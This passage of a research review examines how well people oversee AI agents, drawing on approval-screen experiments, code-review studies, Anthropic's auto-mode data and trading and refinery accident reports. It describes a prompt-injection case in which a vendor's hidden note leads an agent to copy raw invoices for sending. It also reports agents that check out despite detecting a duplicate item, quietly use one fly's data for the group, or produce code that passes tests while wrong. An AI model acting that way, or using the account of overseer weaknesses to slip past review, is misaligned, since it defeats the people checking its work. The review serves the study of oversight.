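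Attackers can make the bad action harder to recognise. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

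In the experiment, 80 unpaid volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of them violations, on one of four approval screens. People who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 55% of the violations. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps reduced it to 33%. The fourth screen gave the same facts as the log but stated the combined consequence of the steps, and people who used it approved 24% of the violations.

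The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt, 39 with the log and 33 with the consequence screen. Participants rated the log and the consequence screen as much more demanding than the conventional prompt. They also approved fewer legitimate requests with these fuller screens, 86% with the consequence screen against 92% with the conventional prompt. The consequence screen's advantage over the log is uncertain. The adjusted difference was about 8 percentage points, with an interval from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point loss. Giving people the missing facts on either screen helped more than the choice between the two. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either screen.

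### Looking for an error in finished work

An overseer may have to check something the agent has already made, such as a script for a laboratory robot, rather than approve an action in advance. The closest experiment to this is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people with at least basic Python completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that the automatic checks caught in two others, and had an error that the checks missed in the remaining two. All participants were warned in the instructions that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

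Participants readily noticed the errors that made the checks fail, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 (39%) that did not. In 65 of those 71 cases they did some checking of their own, so laziness was not the main reason. Much of that checking could not have revealed the error, because they reran the example in the instructions or asked the agent to check its own work.

In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. A test with a cancelled charge would pass, so participants could expose the mistake only if they thought to test a refund. Of the 71 attempts, 40 tested something relevant to the requirements and 35 produced evidence of the error. In five of those 35, the participant saw the evidence but did not realise what it meant.

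In 79% of the cases where people handed over faulty code, they rated their confidence that it met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore could not find its weak approvals by asking overseers how sure they were. The time people spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

People with more programming skill fixed more of the silent errors. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference. These results favour choosing overseers for their knowledge of payments or chemistry over their familiarity with AI tools, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Success also depended heavily on the type of error, as people fixed 75% of the refund mistakes but 8% of the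 mistakes in another task.

### Watching an agent use the web

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people who watch an agent and can stop it. They built 16 web pages, each with one manipulative design, such as a consent box already ticked or an extra item slipped into the shopping cart. Twenty-two participants did the tasks on eight of the pages alone. For the other eight, they watched recordings of Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, and could pause the recording or reject what the agent was doing.

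Participants avoided more of the traps while supervising. The paper's text reports an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its figures show improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. Avoidance of the pre-ticked box, for instance, rose from 33% to 80%. People often avoided a trap without noticing it, because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. They reported noticing manipulation slightly less often than when they worked alone. Several looked only at the item the agent had selected, and 13 said they had to guess why it had made its choices.

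This comparison shows that people did better with an agent than without one, but not that they made the agent safer. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator alone avoided 11 of the traps and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Those five produced nearly all the failures when people were supervising, and between 18% and 75% of participants fell for each of them. As in Yan's experiment, the software was right to refer these decisions to a person, but the person often chose wrongly.

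Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of supervising such agents on live websites, with 48 participants. Strategies built around a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but not with an equally strong improvement in people's success at intervening once a problematic action was visible. Participants' ratings did not consistently favour any one strategy. Their comments suggested that they intervened when something on the screen made a risky moment seem to need their judgement.

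In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) point out that if an agent asks for confirmation only at the end, one early mistake can force a complete restart, while confirming every step is tedious. They watched eight people use an agent and saw a repeated cycle in which the user confirms, diagnoses a problem, corrects it and redoes the work. Their model looks for the schedule of checks that takes the least time overall. This suits a report or a spreadsheet, which can be redone, but a schedule based only on time would undervalue the check just before something irreversible, such as a settled payment or a toxic release.

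### Remedies that researchers have tested

Making overseers form an opinion first, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, has some experimental support. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) gave 199 people a task about the nutrition of meals, with suggestions from a simulated AI. One design made participants decide before they saw the suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error most, so a company that chose its approval software by user satisfaction would probably reject the most effective design. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

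Explanations have a worse record. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that explanations made no reliable difference across the experiments they combined. Hossain and colleagues are more hopeful, concluding from the earlier literature that an explanation can help if it makes the conclusion easier to check.

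For agents, the usual explanation is a record of the steps taken. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, people asked a web-browsing agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

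The second study used answers from an agent using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and compared three kinds of summary. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's process, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process had looked reasonable. People took longer with the checklist, nearly nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

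For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new display and tested it on answers from GPT-5, a 2025 model. Participants who correctly found an error took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. The reported averages imply that this small gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer right answers, and that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

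The wrong actions and answers that got past human checkers in the experiments on agents can be compared, but they differed too much to be ranked strictly.

| Experiment | What the person saw | Errors that got through | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | Every action | 40% | 8 seconds per action |
| Yan | Actions that a language model referred | 46% | 12 seconds per action |
| Hossain and colleagues | A short approval prompt | 55% | 16 seconds per request |
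| Hossain and colleagues | The combined consequence, with evidence | 24% | 33 seconds per request |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | A record of steps, old or new display | 46% | Just under 4 minutes per answer |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code that had passed automatic checks | 61% | 6 to 11 minutes per task, including the work itself |

More time did not by itself improve checking. The best result came from a screen that showed the user's restriction next to the fact that violated it, so the reviewer only had to compare the two. The worst came from a task in which people had to work out for themselves what might be wrong.

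Experiencing failure may also help people catch errors. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent errors they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants were no more likely to run extra checks than before, but their checks more often led them to recognise the error. Practice with the tasks could account for part of the improvement.

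The effect of a single visible failure seems to fade fast. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a task with an obvious error, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If that held for overseers at work, a company that planted known errors to keep them alert would have to do so often, because each would work for only the next few decisions. However, only six people were in the group with the intervening task, so the speed of the decline is little more than a guess.

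### When people distrust good advice or improve on it

People don't always defer to machines. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose between a statistical model's forecasts and human ones. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster. An overseer with this attitude would refuse safe actions and might switch off an agent that was doing better than the staff. In a later paper, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

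Over-trust and distrust can exist in the same approval system. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the screens that made people refuse more violations also made them refuse somewhat more legitimate requests. If an agent proposes extra cooling for an overheating reactor, a wrongful refusal could be the dangerous error, so a plant would have to count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful approvals.

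People also catch problems that software lets through. In the study by Tang and colleagues, one page secretly added a second copy of an item to the cart. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, detected the duplicate but checked out anyway. Of the participants who did the same task alone, 70% avoided buying the extra item, because they knew what they had come to buy and could see that the cart was wrong.

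This fits the rest of the evidence quite well. People tend to do better when they have a clear idea of the right outcome to compare with what they see. They do badly when an agent's work is plausible and the error lies in something they would have to think of for themselves. An employee who knows that a supplier's invoices never exceed $20,000 has a fair chance of stopping one for $200,000, but much less chance of noticing a changed account number on one for $18,400.

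### How far the results carry over to trading desks, laboratories and plants

Errors were much more common in these experiments than they would be in most workplaces. Half the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were violations, and four of the six programs in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues contained errors. Rare errors are probably harder to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people search cluttered images for a target, much as airport screeners do. The participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

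Researchers use so many errors because volunteers can't review nearly enough requests in an hour to measure detection at a low error rate. Roughly estimating a detection rate takes about 100 errors, which would require 10,000 requests if one in a hundred contained an error. A company with a busy agent could reach 10,000 requests in a few weeks.

Other differences favour professionals. They know the work, they are accountable for the results, and alarms and fixed limits back them up. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants admitted to making less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes". But volunteers in these studies are fresh and do the job for an hour or two at most, while a professional may have approved the same agent's requests for months without finding anything wrong.

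Among trading decisions, the approval experiments apply best to those that can wait half a minute, such as whether to let an agent place an unusually large order. The fastest reviewers in those experiments took about 8 seconds, much too slow for an agent that trades continuously. A scientist who reviews an agent's script before a laboratory robot runs it is in nearly the same position as the programmers who checked code. The scientist has an extra safeguard, because a trial run with water can expose some mistakes before they spoil a sample.

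The evidence is weakest for chemical plants. None of the experiments on agents required a person to take over a physical process that kept changing while they diagnosed the fault. The simulated flight in the 1999 experiment came closer, but its participants were students using an aid far simpler than an AI agent. Plants that already train operators on simulators could test such a takeover, with an agent controlling the simulated plant and faults that the operators don't expect.

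## Field studies of people supervising AI agents at work

Field studies rarely show what share of an AI agent's errors people catch, because nobody at work has a complete list of them, whereas experimenters plant the errors themselves. Field studies can show what people do when no researcher has chosen the task, the screen or the length of the session, including whether they check the agent's work at all. They also reveal mistakes that an experimenter might not think to plant. The studies below come from science, software and medicine, and none follows people who supervise agents on a trading desk or in a chemical plant.

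### Scientists checking agents in a biology laboratory

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology team that tests whether coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary laboratory analysis. The team's biologists and computer scientists turn pieces of their own work into repeatable tasks, run agents on them under fixed conditions, and then review the outputs, logs and failures. Passi and Singh observed the team's discussions and talked to its members. They report detailed cases without counts, so their work shows how oversight can fail but not how often.

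One study divides effective oversight into four components. Overseers need to know what the agent can and can't do, observe its actions and intermediate steps, control what it may do, and be able to intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button only helps an overseer who can tell when to press it. Builders of the systems examined had put most of their effort into intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

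These components overlap with the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed. Knowledge and observation make up epistemic access, while control and intervention make up causal power. Self-control and fitting intentions have no counterpart among the components, so a bored overseer with excellent software could have all four components and still miss a problem. Passi and Singh do, however, ask employers to give overseers enough time, training and authority.

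Passi and Singh also distinguish three practices: auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering it before it starts.

By reviewing an agent's steps, the team caught an error in an analysis of fruit flies that a check of the output alone would have missed. The agent had to compare the flies' speed with a light on and off by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used one fly to stand in for all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the final numbers fell within the accepted range. With different flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

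Auditing of this kind takes a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a system of five agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

In the monitoring example, the lead researcher used a quick visual check rather than a live feed of an agent at work. The task was to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment of its walk. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a graph of the two should show one rising as the other falls. If it doesn't, there is an error earlier in the analysis.

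A smaller error can leave the same graph looking plausible. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The shift produces wrong labels only at the frames where a leg lands or lifts, so a scientist who checked frames at random would find most of them correct. An automatic test on a short recording with known answers would probably catch this error more reliably than a person.

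When steering the agent, the team had difficulty deciding how much to tell it. A minimal prompt gave it the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt cost more to run. Detailed instructions can prevent only the mistakes that the scientist foresees. The project's supervisor also worried that a very detailed prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the test. An agent that passes with an expert's prompt may fail with an ordinary user's, so a laboratory deciding whether to trust an agent should test it with the instructions its staff would write.

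This team was unusually well placed to find errors because its members knew the science, had designed the tasks and were looking for failures. A researcher who just wants a quick result would have less reason to open the log after seeing plausible numbers.

### The shortcuts developers take

Software developers have supervised agents at work for longer than most professionals. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years' programming experience. The interviewer asked them what they did before, during and after an agent's run.

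Most of the people studied rarely watched an agent while it worked. They gave it small tasks that it could finish quickly, set limits and agreed a plan beforehand, and reviewed the result afterward. Intervening partway often didn't help. One developer said that an agent would not get back on track after a correction, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. An arrangement that looks like a human on the loop may therefore have nobody watching for most of the run.

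Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts in how developers reviewed finished work. One was to treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. A developer who did this would miss an agent that agreed to average data from every fly and then used data from only one. Another was to accept passing tests as proof that the code was correct. A developer who relied only on test results would fix none of the errors that got past the automatic checks in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

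Developers also skimmed summaries and code for anything odd, and they trusted the agent more in areas they didn't know. One developer, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that it looked right. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two language models can share a misconception.

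These habits are partly a response to the volume of code that agents produce. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer who produced a few hundred lines of code a week before adopting agents and between 10,000 and 20,000 afterwards. At 250 lines an hour, reviewing even 10,000 lines would fill a 40-hour week. Developers also reviewed code more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that colleagues would depend on, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. That seems reasonable, provided that the developer judges the stakes correctly.

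The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. All 17 developers were describing their own habits, and 12 of them worked for Microsoft, which sells coding agents and also employed the researchers. Samir Passi co-wrote this study, *The Oversight Fallacy*, and the paper by Mitchell and colleagues arguing that oversight degrades the overseer, so the agreement among the three isn't independent confirmation.

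### How often people approve, interrupt or stop checking

The most detailed usage figures come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of its own coding agent, Claude Code. New users had all the agent's actions approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, Blockchain News reported. By the time users reached 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, and half of them lasted less than about 45 seconds.

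The two trends are compatible if people, as they gain experience, move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and interrupting it to stop a bad action. More interruptions may mean that people are watching closely, but could also mean that they are giving the agent harder work.

Part of the rise in automatic approval may be unrelated to trust. Anthropic notes that Claude Code originally required approval for each action by default, so some users may have been changing the setting to suit their preferences. The approval data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the following February, a user needed about five a day, so the most experienced group are very heavy users, who may have been keener on automation from the start.

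Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to act, but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off altogether, a setting that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as unsafe in most situations. The announcement doesn't give the number of requests, plans or sessions behind these percentages.

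Anthropic published them to explain why it was replacing most approvals with "auto mode", in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) decides what to block. The company has a commercial interest in the change. It reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code).

Bad requests were very common in the earlier approval studies, and the announcement also includes an experiment that addresses this weakness. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

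Adding human approval to the classifier would have blocked only six more commands, for a total of 943, or 89.6%. But the classifier's developer ran the comparison, and the testers were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose. An employee about to delete the company's customer records might check more carefully.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is less convincing. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The harm was also graded by a language model rather than a person.

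Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Given the testers' results, this advice makes sense only if people review few enough actions to stay attentive.

### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove careless review

An approval rate depends on both how many requests deserve approval and how carefully people check them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and two overseers each approve 97%. One checks carefully and refuses nine of the harmful requests, along with 21 harmless ones that look doubtful. The other refuses 30 at random and has less than a one-in-three chance of stopping even one harmful request.

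The higher rejection rate for plans shows that users don't approve everything automatically. But people often reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, so the rate doesn't show how well they recognize dangerous plans.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked how 400 people's reviews of pull requests written by AI agents changed over time. The data covered 11,429 reviews from public software projects, with at least ten pull requests reviewed by each person. The researchers divided each person's reviews into ten equal stages. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first stage to 42.4% in the last, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

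In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient towards everyone. The agents' pull requests hadn't become smaller either. The increase in approvals of agents' code also followed the number of reviews a person had done more closely than the calendar date, which counts against the idea that newer agents simply wrote better code.

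Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers had learned that the agents deserved more trust, a growing backlog pushed them towards approval, or habit had made them less careful. They favour habit, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. This evidence isn't decisive, because reviewers usually comment when they find something wrong, so better code would also attract fewer comments. The code could have improved as reviewers gained experience, regardless of the date, if they had learned to give agents clearer tasks. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality.

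A company could distinguish these explanations by checking what share of approved actions later turned out to be wrong. If approvals rise while that share stays flat or falls, the overseers may have good reason to trust the agent. For payments, supplier complaints and monthly account reconciliation would supply much of this information. The check is less useful where one undetected error could cause a toxic release, because the company can't wait for such errors to accumulate.

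### Whether people lose skill when AI helps them

Bainbridge predicted that operators' skills would fade when automation did their work. Medicine provides a partial test, because some doctors use AI on some days and work without it on others. In colonoscopy, software can mark possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Doctors look particularly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

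*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 procedures. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

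Over-reliance on the software could explain the fall, but so could several other changes:

- Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Both the patients and the pace of work may have changed.
- Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers the expected number of adenomas, although more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. But the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that other differences probably remained.
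- The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average even if nobody's skill changes.
- The study has no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so it can't show whether they were rushing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible cause.

The results with AI switched on also raise doubts. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before it arrived. If they had lost only the ability to work without help, the assisted rate should have been at least as high as before. The lower rate may reflect a change in patients or workload, although the difference could be due to chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

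*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in Norway that found no lasting loss of skill. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI. The rate at which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres was 29.7% before the doctors used AI and 30.0% after its removal. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%, a difference well within the range of chance.

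Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect on the Polish doctors may have been temporary. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers retested them, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. An overseer who works with an agent every day and must suddenly take over is more like the Polish doctors. Skill that returns after a few weeks without AI would be little help to a plant operator who has to act within minutes.

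Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so neither could fully separate the effect of AI from other changes over time. A plant or trading firm could measure the effect of an agent more reliably by testing how well its staff perform unassisted before it introduces the agent, then repeating the test at intervals with both those who use the agent and those who don't.

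## What accident and incident reports show

After a serious failure, investigators can demand logs, messages and testimony, which researchers who observe people at work can rarely do. Investigators can often establish to the minute what an overseer saw and did, and when the harm stopped. Most well-documented cases involve conventional automation in trading and chemical processing, but AI companies also disclosed several incidents with their own agents in 2026.

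Accident reports can help explain why oversight failed in a particular case, but they can't show how often it works. The remedy depends on why it failed. If nobody was watching, the company needs an overseer or an automatic alarm. An overloaded overseer needs fewer and clearer warnings, and one who sees the problem but can't stop it needs a working stop control and permission to use it. The reports miss most successful interventions, since a trader who spots a mistyped order before sending it has no reason to tell a regulator. Investigators also know the outcome, which can make a missed warning look more obvious than it was at the time.

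### A trader and 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the bank a total of £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) give an almost second-by-second account of the events.

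The trader did check the order, but in a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the price of the index. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000, which was the expected figure apart from the minus sign. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total. Many of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment made the same kind of mistake, by running a check that could not have revealed the error.

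At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, 18 of which were visible without scrolling. Of the 711, 65 concerned hard blocks, which cancel an order even if the trader objects. The other 646 were soft warnings, and the trader could dismiss all of them with one click. One soft warning should have shown that the total was far too large, but because market data was missing, it showed only that the software could not find the total. That warning was at the bottom of the list, and the trader dismissed the soft warnings without scrolling down.

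A final window then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". That single figure was more than 3,000 times the intended amount, so overload can't explain the click. Approval fatigue is a plausible explanation, but neither regulator established what the trader was thinking.

Automatic controls stopped most of the orders:

| What happened to the orders | Value |
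|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them before they reached the trading system | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them because data was missing or a market was closed | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended them after trading began | $163 billion |
| They remained free to trade until the trader cancelled them | $24.6 billion |
| The bank sold the shares | $1.4 billion |

The staff responsible for monitoring trading did much less. The team that normally watched orders from the bank's own desks was on scheduled leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48. Within six seconds of the start of trading, 284 alerts about oversized orders appeared on that desk's monitoring system, which linked them to a single trader. The desk didn't escalate any of them. When European share prices fell, its staff phoned around the bank and read newswires to find out why. A second monitoring team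 used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later.

According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the trader found the error while checking that a junior colleague had recorded a related trade correctly. The risk screen, which the trader opened at 09:07, should have shown a large positive position but showed a negative one that was growing quickly. The trader went back, saw the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. By then an index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%. The error cost Citigroup $48 million.

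Trading had begun at 08:56:40, so the trader took about ten minutes to notice the problem and another three and a half to understand it and cancel the orders. A perfect kill switch would have saved only part of those three and a half minutes, but a hard limit on the total value of a basket would have cancelled everything before trading began. Citigroup had applied such a limit to its New York desk since 2013 but had never extended it to London.

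Automatic limits also depend on people to set them correctly and keep them up to date. One control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far from the price when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. The FCA concluded that at 5% the control would have suspended more of the orders. A company that loosens an agent's limits to deal with unusual conditions could easily forget to tighten them again.

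Citigroup also had an earlier warning about its alerts. In May 2018 a client wanted the bank to buy and sell the same shares at the same price, which should have cancelled out. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase but didn't see the alert for the rejected sale until the market had closed, and the bank lost $2.7 million. Its monitoring system couldn't rank alerts by the amount of money at stake, so staff worked through them in sequence. An internal review concluded that the system needed to rank them. Ranking also made a difference in the earlier example of the overseer with 600 actions a day.

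### Alarms that came too fast to read

The operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, had hours to act but poor information. On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted several parts of the refinery, and lightning started a fire. Staff shut down every unit of the cracking plant except the main one, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. About five hours later, an explosion started a major fire.

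*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, describes the direct cause. A valve had closed while the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel that now had no outlet. When it was full, the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which leads to the chimney that burns off waste gas. The flare system couldn't handle the liquid, a pipe failed, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and caught fire. The safest course was to let the fires burn, and they lasted until Tuesday evening.

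In roughly the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. Yan's participants spent about 8 seconds on each simple request. At that rate, the two operators could have read about 165 alarms in 11 minutes if they had divided them perfectly and done nothing else, but they also had to run the refinery.

Extra operators would have helped to read the alarms, but they might still have missed the cause. The HSE found that the control panel's graphics didn't give the necessary overview of the process. It would have helped the operators most to see that liquid was entering the vessel and none was leaving. That comparison would have given them reason to doubt the valve reading, whereas each alarm covered only one part of the disturbance. Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen gave reviewers a similar overview of an agent's steps.

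The alarms also came late in the sequence. The operators could have shut the unit down for most of the five hours, and the HSE lists the attempts to keep it running among the failures that led to the accident. Shutting down a large unit is expensive, and the disturbance may have looked manageable to the operators. If a shutdown condition had been set in advance, such as a maximum time for a vessel to fill without emptying, they would not have had to make that decision during an emergency.

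A refinery could now ask an AI agent to explain 275 alarms briefly, and an accurate explanation would have helped the operators greatly that day. But an agent that relied on the same valve reading might have told them confidently that the outlet was open. Like the operators, the agent would have needed to compare readings that should agree to catch the error.

### Trying to repair a system while it trades

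Senior staff at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, saw a problem almost as soon as it began to cost money but couldn't work out what it was, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent customers' orders to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and no second technician checked the work. That server still held an old function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The function had once stopped sending orders when a customer's request was complete, but a change in 2005 disconnected the part that kept count, and nobody tested the function after that.

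On 1 August the new code went into use. From about 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent emails that mentioned the old function and identified an error. It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. They had almost an hour and a half in which they might have found the fault before it did any harm. At this stage Knight's problem was the lack of an overseer, because nobody had a duty to read the emails.

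When the market opened, the missed server began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account when the market opened. Their monitoring screen didn't sound alarms or display each account's limits, so they had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy, so its figures were inaccurate when staff most needed them. Positions in the account came from several sources, and staff couldn't quickly tell which.

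The technology team then tried to find and fix the fault while the servers kept trading. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

Someone at Knight could presumably have disconnected the servers, but the firm had no procedure for deciding when to do so, and its staff would have had to interrupt customers' trading without knowing what was wrong. In terms of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, the overseers probably had the causal power to stop the harm but lacked the knowledge to choose the right action. A more powerful shutdown control wouldn't have helped much without a rule for when to use it.

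An automatic limit would have stopped the orders without waiting for staff to decide. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order. The firm built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions in 45 minutes. At that average pace, it would have passed $2 million in roughly one second. If the limit had stopped the servers at that point, staff could have taken as long as they needed to find the fault.

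Knight had a smaller accident the previous October, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed the causes of that mistake but didn't check whether its other systems could send bad orders for different reasons, and the SEC criticised it for responding so narrowly. Companies that use AI agents face the same temptation, because it is easy to add an instruction forbidding each mistake after it happens, but the next mistake will probably be different.

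### A pause that didn't wait for a diagnosis

An automatic stop worked much better in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within minutes. The crash began on an already bad day for the market, when a fund manager used an algorithm to sell a large number of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

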